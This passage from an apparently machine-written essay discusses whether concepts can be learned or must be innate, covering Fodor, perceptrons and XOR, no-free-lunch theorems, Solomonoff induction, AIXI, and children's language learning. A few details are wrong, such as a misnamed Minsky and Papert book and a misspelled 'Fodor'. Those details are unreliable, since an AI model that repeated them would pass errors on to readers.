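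People learn to shoot a basketball without stating hypotheses about it, and perhaps they learn some concepts that way too. This reply denies premise 1. The one-weight learner is a simple example. It reached 1.609 by reducing its error, without forming the hypothesis that a mile is 1.609 kilometres. Rothschild thinks larger AI systems that learn this way have weakened the old case for nativism.

But removing the hypotheses doesn't remove the limit on what a system can learn. Take exclusive-or, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. A threshold unit, the simplest artificial neuron, receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 if the total is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR it would have to meet four conditions:

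- b ≤ 0, so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + b > 0, so that it outputs 1 when only x₁ is 1
- w₂ + b > 0, so that it outputs 1 when only x₂ is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 1

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b isn't positive, subtracting it can't make the total smaller. So w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, which contradicts the last condition.

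The standard way to train such a unit is Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. If the unit wrongly outputs 0, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. If it wrongly outputs 1, the rule subtracts them instead. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, notes that a perceptron can learn any distinction for which suitable weights exist. For XOR there are none. If the unit starts with zeros and goes through the four cases in order, this is its third pass, which begins with w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0 and b = 1:

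| Inputs | Right answer | Unit's answer | w₁, w₂, b after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

The unit gets all four cases wrong and finishes with the numbers it started with, so every later pass will be identical.

A network can compute XOR if it has two extra units, known as a hidden layer, between the inputs and the output. One outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0), and the other only if both are (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0). The output unit subtracts the "both" signal from the "at least one" signal and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that gradient descent could train a network with a hidden layer to compute XOR, using smooth units in place of all-or-nothing ones. They did not have to specify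 what the hidden units should detect. *One AI or Many?* notes that people had read Minsky and Papert's book on perceptrons as the end of neural networks, although the limits the book proved applied only to networks with one layer.

These two systems illustrate the part of Fodor's argument that survives, which is that training moves a system only within the space of functions its architecture can represent. XOR was outside the single unit's space and inside the larger network's before either was trained. A learning rule could add hidden units whenever learning stalled, much as Sutton and Javed propose to keep adding units, but then the space of the whole system included the larger networks from the start.

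It's less clear that everything in the space should be called innate. Papert (1980), in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, raised this problem at Royaumont with a perceptron in which each detector covers only a tiny patch of a picture. The perceptron can learn to tell whether the picture contains fewer than, say, three blobs. A theorem of Euler's explains how. On a grid, count the black squares, subtract the number of pairs that share an edge, and add the number of solid two-by-two blocks. A single two-by-two blob gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The total equals the number of blobs as long as none of them has a hole, and a threshold unit can calculate it from local detectors. Papert pointed out that someone who didn't know the theorem could study the complete wiring diagram and find nothing resembling number. He thought that number was innate in this machine in some senses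 and not in others.

Chomsky and Foder replied that the machine has the concept "connected", because it applies it correctly to all and only the connected figures. But it fails to do this when figures can have holes. A ring of eight squares gives 8 − 8 = 0, so a ring with a separate dot beside it gives 1, the same as a dot alone. It seems more accurate to say that the machine can calculate a sum that matches the number of blobs in pictures without holes than to say it had the concept built in.

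### How children learn to count

Thirty years after Royaumont, a panel convened by Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) was still asking whether a child can ever acquire a new conceptual primitive. The psychologist Susan Carey thinks so, and uses number as her example. She denies premise 2 because she thinks a child can begin with a word that has no meaning yet and use it as a placeholder.

Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" like a nursery rhyme. If you ask for one toy, they hand you one, but if you ask for three, they grab a handful. Over the following months they learn what "two" means, and later "three", apparently by matching the words to small sets of objects, which even infants can keep track of. Then, instead of learning the numbers one at a time, they notice that the next word in the rhyme means one more object, and they extend this to the rest of the list. "Seven"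 now gets an exact meaning from its place in the rhyme, although nothing in the child's earlier system could represent exactly seven things. Carey calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. Quine.

The philosopher Georges Rey objects that the child could express these numbers all along, and that Carey explains only how the ability came into use. A computer model that Piantadosi published with Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman in 2012 makes the disagreement easier to see. It starts with a few operations, such as removing an object from a set and finding the next word in the list, and looks for the combination that best explains how adults use number words. With enough examples, it arrives at this procedure:

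- If the set has one object in it, say "one".
- Otherwise, take one object out, count the rest by this same procedure, and say the next word.

To count three objects, the model removes one, then another, until a single object is left. It assigns "one" to that object, "two" to the pair and "three" to the whole set. The model starts with no concept of seven and ends up able to count seven things. But it couldn't have represented this solution if its designers hadn't given it recursion, the ability to use a procedure inside itself. Carey's account explains how a child gets a concept it previously had no way of using. This doesn't refute Rey, because he counts a concept as expressible if the right combination of what the learner already had was possible.

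### Being able to build a concept and having it

The remaining replies deny premise 4, that anyone who can express a concept already has it. Logic gates are a good test of this premise. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Engineers can build every other logical operation out of it, and four NANDs make XOR:

```
n = NAND(a, b)
p = NAND(a, n)
q = NAND(b, n)
XOR = NAND(p, q)
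```

If a is 1 and b is 0, then n is 1, p is 0, q is 1, and the result is 1. If a and b are both 1, then n is 0, p and q are 1, and the result is 0.

A learner whose only primitive is NAND can express XOR before it has learned anything, because four NAND gates, wired correctly, compute it. But it can't use XOR to sort examples or make a plan until it finds that wiring. If each gate takes its inputs from the two original inputs and any earlier gates, there are 2,700 ways to wire four gates. Only two give XOR, and they are the same circuit with the middle gates swapped, so a learner choosing at random would be right on average once in 1,350 tries. It's hard to see what we gain by saying that it had the concept from the start.

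Fodor's 2008 argument that even complex concepts can't be learned depends on ignoring this difference. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) describe a dancer who misses the class on a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. She watches the others, forms a description of the steps and corrects its mistakes. Eventually she realises that she has left out only one move, casting up before the final turn, and puts together the full sequence of eight. She tests hypotheses throughout, but she has all the evidence she needs before she has the finished concept, so her learning isn't circular. If she were less confident, she might put the sequence together first and check it afterwards. Margolis and Laurence argue that even then she has learned the concept by the time she starts checking. This seems right, although she already knew every individual move and so gained no expressive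 power in Fodor's sense.

Rule and Piantadosi replace the yes-or-no question of whether a learner has a concept with a quantity:

degree of possession = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the number of bits needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is how many of those bits the learner still has to get from outside. One example is a set of word processors that can all display *The Hobbit*, whose text contains about 587,000 bits.

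| What the program has | Bits the user must supply | Share already in the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary keyboard | about 587,000 | almost none |
| A button for each sentence, unlabelled | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each chapter, unlabelled | about 57 | 99.99% |
| One button for the whole book | hardly any | almost all |

The figure for chapters, about 57, is the base-2 logarithm of 19!, the number of orders in which a user can press nineteen buttons. (For sentences, Rule and Piantadosi print 36,316 bits and 94% because they used a natural logarithm instead.) A user can type any book on each of these programs, so they have the same expressive power, but they differ enormously in how much of *The Hobbit* they contain.

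By the same reckoning, the learner that wires NAND gates at random needs about 10.4 bits to pick out XOR, since 2 to the power 10.4 is about 1,350. If experience raises the probability of the right circuit from one in 1,350 to one in two, the learner needs only one more bit. Fodor dismissed this kind of change as a new belief about an old concept, but on Rule and Piantadosi's measure it's also a large step towards having the concept. For the single threshold unit, R is infinite, because no amount of information will let it compute XOR. R can also be finite but larger than T, and Rule and Piantadosi suggest this is why relativity is so hard for people used to thinking of space and time as Newton did.

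Rule and Piantadosi's formula counts information but leaves out what the learner can do with it. A program with one button for *The Hobbit* can display the book and do nothing else with it, though Rule and Piantadosi don't claim that having a text is the same as having a concept. Their measure still makes Fodor's conclusion much less alarming, because a child may be able to express "carburettor" at birth and yet need to get nearly all the information in the concept from the world.

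Rule and Piantadosi also reject Fodor's claim that concepts without definitions have no parts. A computer stores a letter as bits, not as simpler letters. The concept "dachshund" might likewise consist of small computations that are unnamed and aren't themselves concepts, which would explain why dictionaries define words like "paint" so poorly. They argue that "dog" and "cat" must differ internally, or the mind couldn't tell them apart. This shows that concepts can have parts, but not that children assemble concepts from them, since even a circuit that was in place at birth can be described in terms of NAND gates.

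### When the space contains every computable function

Some systems are Turing-universal: they can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Rule and Piantadosi think the human mind is one of them. Turing based his abstract machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people learn to use and reason about universal programming languages. If Rule and Piantadosi are right, Fodor's conclusion that learning never adds expressive power is true of people, but only because the human mind can already express any computation.

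The evidence is a little weaker than they suggest. A very simple device can be universal if it has unlimited paper to write on, so someone who works through a program with pencil and paper may show only that the person and the paper together are universal. Similarly, an ordinary neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of work on each input, but it can compute more if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back.

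It is also strange to assume that a child has unlimited time and memory. A NAND learner that can handle only four operations at once can express XOR, but not "an odd number of these three switches are on", which normally takes eight NANDs. If it stores XOR under a name and treats it as a single operation, it can express the new concept in two steps, by applying XOR to the first two switches and then to that result and the third switch. Psychologists call this chunking. Rule and Piantadosi argue that it lets a mind with limited memory learn concepts that it couldn't express before. Memory limits therefore matter a great deal for what a real learner can come to think. Fodor knew that they matter in practice but considered them theoretically uninteresting.

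Fodor's point therefore gives nativism little support when the learner is universal. A nativist can say that the learner had every concept from the beginning only in the sense that a keyboard already contains every book. Carey calls this way of talking about possession "unproblematic, but empty", because even the most extreme opponent of nativism could agree with it.

But a universal space doesn't help the empiricist much either. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and a learner that ran them as programs at a million a second would need about 36 years to try them all. At 60 bits it would need more than 36,000 years. The learner needs a way to try promising programs early, and it also has to prefer some of the many programs that fit its experience equally well. A general preference for simple programs, or for programs that reuse parts that worked before, might help with nearly all of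 this, while an innate concept of "carburettor" would help with only one small part.

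## How much must be built into a learner?

Two programs can fit everything a learner has seen and still make different predictions about what comes next. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that past experience can't justify trusting either of them. Bread has nourished people so far, and everyone expects the next loaf to do the same. Logic doesn't guarantee this, since a loaf that poisoned its eater would involve no contradiction. Nature's past regularity can't justify the expectation either, because citing it as evidence assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point at issue. Hume accepted that people reason this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes, and asked what the reasoning is based on.

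The computer scientist David Wolpert stated the problem mathematically in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert is a professor, describes their "no-free-lunch" theorems as a precise version of Hume's observation.

### Four inputs and three labels

Suppose a learner has to label each of four inputs 0 or 1, which it can do in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A teacher reveals three of the labels.

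| Input | Label shown | OR | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | ? | 1 | 0 |

Only two of the 16 functions fit these labels, OR and XOR. OR outputs 1 for the last input and XOR outputs 0, so whichever answer a learner gives, it is right for one function and wrong for the other. The teacher could have shown seven other sets of three labels, and each would also have left exactly two functions that differ on the last input. Over all 16 functions, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen labels right, including one that always answers 0.

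This result depends on counting all 16 functions as equally likely. That is the same as choosing each label by a coin toss, so the first three labels give no information about the fourth. The single threshold unit doesn't treat all the functions as equally likely, because it can't compute XOR. Once it fits the three labels, it must therefore answer 1 for the fourth. If the function is OR nine times out of ten, this bias makes the unit right 90% of the time.

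*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert's own later account, describes two scientists with the same set of favourite learning algorithms. One uses whichever algorithm did best on held-out data, and the other uses whichever did worst. Averaged over all functions, they perform equally well. Under later theorems, one algorithm can be slightly better than another on most problems only if it is far worse on the rest. A learner that averaged 51% on 98 of every 100 problems would have to average 1% on the other two.

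Real-world labels are not assigned at random. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, so randomly assigning a yes-or-no label to each one produces a list of about a million random bits, and typically no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard bound that at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings have a description at least k bits shorter than the string itself. By that bound, fewer than one function in 10²⁹ can be shortened by even 100 bits.

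Labels that people care about can be compressed far more than that. You can compress labels with any network that predicts them better than chance, by storing the network and a record of its errors. Goldblum and colleagues did this with labels for photographs and tables of data, and in most cases the network and the corrections together took much less space than the labels. Randomly chosen labels can almost never be compressed this much.

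Another version of the theorem, which involves no averaging, shows that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. This is true whatever the world is like, but it matters only if such tasks come up. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to the idea that a learning algorithm takes in only data. Many standard algorithms also need a model, such as the assumption that the answer is a straight line. We can ask such an algorithm to do as well as possible with its model, but we shouldn't expect it to succeed on every problem.

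Marcus cites Wolpert's theorem to show that a learner must have some innate algorithms. That's correct, but the theorem doesn't imply that the learner needs innate assumptions about faces or grammar. A preference for simple functions is also a bias, and it applies to every subject.

### Solomonoff's preference for short programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out how a learner would make predictions if it took this preference to its limit. The learner considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, which is the chance of typing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. It discards programs as they make wrong predictions and predicts what comes next by combining the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

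For illustration, imagine that only three programs exist. Their shares of the vote change as the learner sees 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share at first | After 0, 1 | After all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Print 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Alternate 0 and 1 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 20% | 94% | 100% |
| Print 0101, then 0 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 1% | 6% | 0% |

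After two symbols, both remaining programs fit equally well, and the learner expects the alternation to continue only because the program that predicts it is shorter. The longer program keeps a small share of the probability in case it turns out to be right.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a very short proof that Solomonoff's mixture never predicts much worse than any program in it. Suppose a predictor loses −log₂(p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p, so that a guess of one half loses one bit and a correct certainty loses nothing. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is a sum, and one of the terms is the program's probability multiplied by its weight. The mixture's probability is therefore at least as large as that term, and taking logarithms shows that the mixture loses at most −log₂(weight) bits more than the program. For a program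 100 bits long, the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it. If the sequence comes from a computable source, the mixture's predictions also converge on the right probabilities.

No computer can run this method. Calculating the vote exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print the observed sequence, and no general procedure can distinguish a slow program from one that will never print anything more. A shortcut wouldn't help, because of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. His argument begins by supposing that a computable predictor could eventually learn every computable sequence.

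1. Run the predictor and see which next symbol it considers no more likely than the other.
2. Write down that symbol as the next one in the sequence.
3. Repeat this forever.

A computer can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the right symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. Every learner that anyone could build will therefore fail to learn some computable pattern, though that pattern may be about as complicated as the learner itself. If brains are computable, people have the same limit, and it doesn't prevent them from thinking.

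The guarantee also supports simplicity less than it seems to. Sterkenburg points out that the proof works for any weights that leave no program at zero, so the guarantee depends on including every program rather than on preferring short ones. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. In a language built from NAND gates, OR takes three gates and XOR takes four. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, XOR is a + b, while OR is a + b + ab. Given the same three labels, a learner that prefers short programs would therefore choose OR in the first language and XOR in the second.

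Any universal language can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of language changes the total number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by only a limited amount. That limit can be enormous, though, and a learner that runs for only a short time may never recover from a bad choice.

### AIXI, and how a bad start can last forever

Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting with his theoretical agent AIXI. In Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the whole agent fits on one line:

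```
a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(o_k, r_k) ... max(a_m) Σ(o_m, r_m) [r_k + ... + r_m] Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)
```

Here a is an action, o an observation and r a reward, while k is the current step and m the last step of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that would produce exactly these observations and rewards given the agent's actions, and it weights each program as Solomonoff did. The square brackets hold the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible observations and rewards at each step and pick the best action in response, through step m.

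Suppose the agent has two buttons, and only two programs fit its history. In the 10-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, left gives 0.5 and right gives 1. The two extra bits make the second program a quarter as likely as the first, so the probabilities are 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. With one turn remaining, the agent presses left for a certain 0.5, because right averages only 0.2. With ten turns remaining, pressing left every time yields 5. Trying right once and then keeping to the better button yields 4.5 under the first program and 10 under the second, an average of 5.6. The agent therefore tries the right button without a separate instruction to explore.

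*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly this can go wrong with a different reference machine, the universal computer that determines how long each program is. Suppose a third world has a very short program. Left pays 0.5 in it, but pressing right even once ends all reward. If this world starts with 90% of the probability and the others have 8% and 2%, trying right first is now worth 0.56 over ten turns instead of 5.6. The agent always presses left, however long it lives. If right really pays 1, the agent never finds out, because left pays the same in all three worlds.

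Leike and Hutter proved that, for any computable course of action, someone can choose a reference machine that makes AIXI keep to that course as long as it expects more than some tiny future reward. An AIXI agent that earns a point for every symbol it predicts correctly can get stuck getting a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The choice of machine also undermines the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, since AIXI can score close to the minimum on one machine, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on another.

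Another argument that AIXI is the best agent was that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter found that the same is true of every possible agent, because for any agent, some environment rewards its choice at some moment and punishes every alternative.

A predictor sees the same data whatever it predicts, so enough evidence can correct bad initial assumptions. But an agent's actions partly determine what it sees, so bad assumptions can keep it from the evidence that would correct them. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Extra exploration helps it learn about other actions, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but Leike and Hutter warn that one such remedy requires actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous. A learner that must survive while it learns seems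 to need some initial sense of what is safe to try.

Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described a limited version that outperforms any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most time t per step. It needs time on the order of t × 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t for programs of only 100 bits. A much cruder approximation, which replaces the class of all programs with a far narrower one, learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. Hutter also considered putting AIXI in a robot. It would start with essentially no knowledge of our world, and without a teacher it would run out of battery.

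### Do neural networks prefer simple answers?

Gradient descent has no term for program length, yet ordinary networks seem to have a bias toward simplicity similar to Solomonoff's. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on number sequences generated by small formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the complexity of its formula. Larger versions of GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

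GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the regular patterns in its human-written training text. So Goldblum and colleagues also had the smaller GPT-2 generate strings of two symbols while its weights were still random. Strings that repeat a short pattern, such as 0000000000 or 0101010101, came up far more often than chance would predict. Some of the bias must therefore come from the architecture and the way engineers set the starting weights. Training then strengthened it. Repetition is only one basic form of simplicity, though, so this result doesn't show that an untrained network favours short programs in general.

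In a later experiment covering a wider range of functions, Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew random weights for small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of seven such inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so networks that favoured none of them would almost never produce the same one twice. But the random networks repeatedly produced simple functions. The probability of each function roughly followed 2^(−complexity), where complexity was the function's size when compressed with a standard file-compression method.

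Sterkenburg finds this interesting but sees little reason to connect it with Solomonoff. Every predictor favours the sequences that are short in some code, so a preference for simplicity means little until we know which code. A file compressor is one particular code, and the networks must succeed because that code suits the data people give them. Transformers also differ from Solomonoff's method in how running time affects them. A transformer does a limited amount of work on each input, so it can't easily represent a function whose program is short but takes a long time to run, while Solomonoff's method doesn't penalize long running times.

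Even so, the match with real data is surprisingly broad. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. These networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which was false here. The networks still performed well, and a mathematical bound based on simplicity alone accounted for most of their success.

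### What Sutton, Buckner and Marcus would build in

A preference for simplicity leaves open how much else a practical learner needs. Sutton would build in as little as possible beyond a reward and general methods of discovery, as in his OaK design.

Buckner would include more, because he doesn't think empiricism ever required a learner with almost nothing built in. Marcus had written cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. He took empiricism to mean that r and k are zero and a is close to zero. Buckner replies that not even Locke or Hume held this view. They explained thought with mental faculties that work on any subject, and Buckner argues that successful AI systems have gained rough counterparts of several of these faculties.

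- **Memory** lets a learner use an experience more than once. DeepMind's Atari player stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, which reduced forgetting.
- **Imagination** produces situations that the learner hasn't met, so it can consider the results of an action before taking it.
- **Attention** selects which pieces of information to combine. In a transformer, the model calculates afresh for each input how much every piece of text should affect every other.

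His full set also includes perception and social understanding. These faculties are domain-general, and none of them contains the information that objects are solid or that sentences have verbs. But people designed the machine versions, so the faculties are a substantial part of the learner's initial state.

Marcus put forward a longer list in a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. It combines his own work on symbols with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants. He suggested that AI needs ten things from the start:

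1. representations of objects
2. structured, algebraic representations, in which the same parts can take different roles
3. operations over variables, such as a rule for doubling x that works for any x
4. a distinction between types and tokens, such as dogs in general and this dog
5. the ability to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
6. a way to represent what an object affords, such as a handle that someone can pull
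7. spatiotemporal contiguity, the principle that things are connected in space and time
8. causality
9. translational invariance, which means treating a thing as the same wherever it appears
10. the ability to weigh costs against benefits

He later said that he should certainly have included time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. When the debate's moderator, David Chalmers, asked LeCun which of the ten had to be innate, LeCun said none.

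These proposals are closer than the debate suggests. Variables, types and tokens, and costs and benefits apply to every subject, so an empiricist could build them in without conceding anything. Objects, paths and obstacles are more specific, and Sutton would want the agent to discover them. Marcus himself says that the right length for the list is unknown, and that nobody had systematically tested which innate knowledge helps across many kinds of problem. His case that AI needs more built in than its designers admit relies heavily on what DeepMind built into AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go.

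### What convolution costs and what it saves

Translational invariance has the clearest record of any item on Marcus's list. Suppose a network takes a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels and calculates a new value at each of the 1,024 positions. If every new value can depend on every pixel, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, a little over a million. A convolutional layer calculates each value from a 3 × 3 patch and uses the same weights everywhere, so it has nine. The larger layer can do anything the smaller one can by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the same nine numbers, but it has to learn to do this. If it learns to detect an edge in the top left corner, it still can't detect one in the bottom right, whereas the convolutional layer learns both at once.

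The built-in part of a learner can be written in a few lines of code. Goldblum and colleagues mention a nearly state-of-the-art vision model that fits in 280 characters, not counting the software library it calls. Measured by code length, the designer supplies almost nothing compared with the millions of weights learned from data. But a short instruction can save a learner an enormous number of examples. LeCun advocated convolution in 1989 on the premise that a network can't generalise well on real problems without some prior knowledge of the task.

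The value of building in convolution depends on how much data there is. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, beats a Vision Transformer on the small CIFAR image datasets, but the transformer wins on the much larger ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues trained both, added their outputs and penalised the combined system for relying on the transformer. The system used the convolutional network when that was good enough, and it did well on both small and large datasets. So a designer can build in convolution as a preference that training data can outweigh, instead of a fixed limit.

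Other researchers have built in less than the Vision Transformer, which still divides a picture into patches. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (2024), Nguyen and colleagues gave a transformer single pixels and let it learn which ones were neighbours. On small pictures it did at least as well as with patches. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Bachmann and colleagues went back to plain layers in which every value can depend on every pixel. After training on millions of other pictures, such a network correctly classified about 95% of the pictures in the ten-category CIFAR set. They also trained it on flipped and shifted copies of pictures, so the data supplied some of the knowledge that convolution would have built in.

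Could a general learner choose convolution for itself? Goldblum and colleagues argue that in principle it could. Imagine trying 100 million different models and keeping the one that does best on 20,000 held-out examples. It might seem certain that the winner would just be lucky. But choosing one model out of 100 million takes less than 27 bits of information, and a standard bound guarantees with 99% confidence that its true error is within about 2.4 percentage points of the measured one. (They print 3.4, apparently because they left out a factor of two.)

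The search is the difficult part, because there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 280 characters, and somebody had to think of convolution before it could be an option. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early version, the neocognitron, in 1980. He modelled it on research into the visual system of cats, which evolution had already adapted to a world where things move.

### Must anyone build it in?

*Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (Long, 2024) classifies systems by what is in their initial state. A nativist system starts with some domain-specific features, and an empiricist system starts with only domain-general ones. By this definition, Buckner's faculties are all empiricist, and so is much of Marcus's list. Convolution is harder to classify because its designers had images in mind, but engineers also use it for sound and text.

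Long then asks whether nativism is the only possible way to reach human-level AI, and whether it is the most practical. He thinks it clearly isn't the only possible way. Many arguments to the contrary come from the study of children, who seem to hear too little language to learn its grammar without innate knowledge. An AI system can have vastly more data than a child, so even if these arguments are right about children, they don't apply to AI. Long also considers evolution a compelling argument against nativism in AI, since it produced human minds without a designer who put in the knowledge.

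Marcus had already called a similar argument one of the weakest replies he hears. If evolution counts as learning, he says, then so does every other change over time, and we might as well say that rock formations learn. He regards evolution as a way of building innate knowledge into animals, not as an alternative to it.

Long and Marcus can both be right. Evolution supports Long's point that no engineer has to write such knowledge in, but it produced a newborn's initial state, which may contain as much innate machinery as Marcus wants. An engineer who doesn't want to repeat four billion years of evolution still needs another way to produce that initial state.

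Long sees a practical trade-off between building machinery in directly and letting a system learn or evolve it. He thinks the past decade favours learning, for the reasons in Sutton's bitter lesson. Marcus's best reply is about safety and speed. A young ibex on a cliff could die if it had to learn by falling, and a robot that can walk when it leaves the factory is better than one that still has to learn. But engineers, unlike the ibex's parents, can copy a trained individual, as Sutton proposes. One robot can learn to walk by falling, in a simulation if they like, and its copies will be able to walk from the start without anyone having programmed the skill by hand.

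## How much is built into human and animal minds?

Human children are the only agreed example of a thinker that develops through learning. A newborn can't speak, count or plan, but a few years later it can do all three. If children start with very little built in, general learning is enough to produce at least one kind of thinking system, but if they start with a great deal, part of their ability to think comes from evolution. Raising a baby in a controlled world to find out would be unethical, so researchers instead study the speech children hear, what infants look at, and other animals.

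### Grammar that children seem not to hear

Chomsky argues that children come to know more about grammar than they could have learned from the speech around them. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, sets out this argument from the poverty of the stimulus roughly as follows:

1. Children come to know some fact about their language.
2. They hear only a certain range of speech.
3. They have general ways of learning, such as statistical inference.
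4. Those ways of learning can't get the fact from that speech.
5. So something innate must help them.
6. That innate help is specific to language.
7. So children have innate machinery for language.

Chomsky's standard example is how English turns statements into questions. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, or to move the main "is" of the sentence. The two rules give different results only on longer sentences, such as "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which no adult would say. A child who has heard only short questions is like the learner that had seen three labels and had to choose between OR and XOR. Chomsky thought the wrong rule was simpler, because it only requires going through the words in order. He also thought that many people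 rarely hear a sentence that rules it out.

In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested thirty children aged three to five with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The children made many mistakes, often by saying "is" too many times, but none of them moved the "is" in "who is watching" to the front of the question. In 2008 Ben Ambridge and colleagues recorded a few such errors, so the pattern is strong but has exceptions.

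Critics of the argument have attacked most of its premises. On premise 2, Julie Legate and Charles Yang searched 20,651 questions in recordings of one child's conversations and found 14 that could have settled the matter. A child hears far more speech than anyone records, so the total over several years could be large, but these sentences would still be easy to miss. Critics of premise 4 argue that a child might not need such sentences. "The man who is tall" acts as a single unit elsewhere in English, where "he" can replace all of it, and a child who has learned this would not look inside it for a verb to move. Statistical models trained on speech to children have also selected grammars with nested phrases over grammars without them, though their designers supplied both kinds.

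It is harder to explain how children learn what a language forbids. Given "Selim will sell his car and his bike", English doesn't allow the question "What will Selim sell his car and?" Children learn this although they mostly hear correct sentences and nobody explains the rule. They could perhaps learn it from never hearing such questions. If English allowed them and they made up 1% of all questions, the chance of hearing 1,000 questions without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But if they would make up only one in 100,000, hearing 1,000 questions without one would be almost no evidence that they are forbidden. The child also has to notice this particular gap among all the sentences it has never heard, most of which are good English.

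Dupre points out that a critic has to answer the argument for every such fact and every child. The evidence must have been available, and the child must have been able to notice and use it. But a nativist also has to defend premise 6, which seems the weakest step. The psychologist Michael Tomasello accepts that children have innate systems for finding patterns, reading other people's intentions and cooperating. He denies that any of these evolved only for language.

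Some of the learning seems to be general. The linguist Howard Lasnik, whom Dupre quotes, thinks the biggest step in learning a language is from noise to words. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of unbroken speech made from four nonsense words, such as "bidaku". Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, but across a word boundary this happened only a third of the time. Afterwards the infants listened longer to sequences that broke up the words, so they had evidently learned the pattern. Infants can do the same with musical tones and coloured shapes. This explains how they might find words, but not how they know what Selim can't be asked.

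### Infants and impossible events

Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so psychologists show them events that break a rule and time how long they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published in 1985. Infants of four or five months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, up from a table and over, until they were bored. The experimenters then put a block in its path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the block and stopped against it. In the other, someone secretly removed the block once it was hidden, and the screen swung all the way over. The infants looked longer at the second event, as if they expected the hidden block to still be there.

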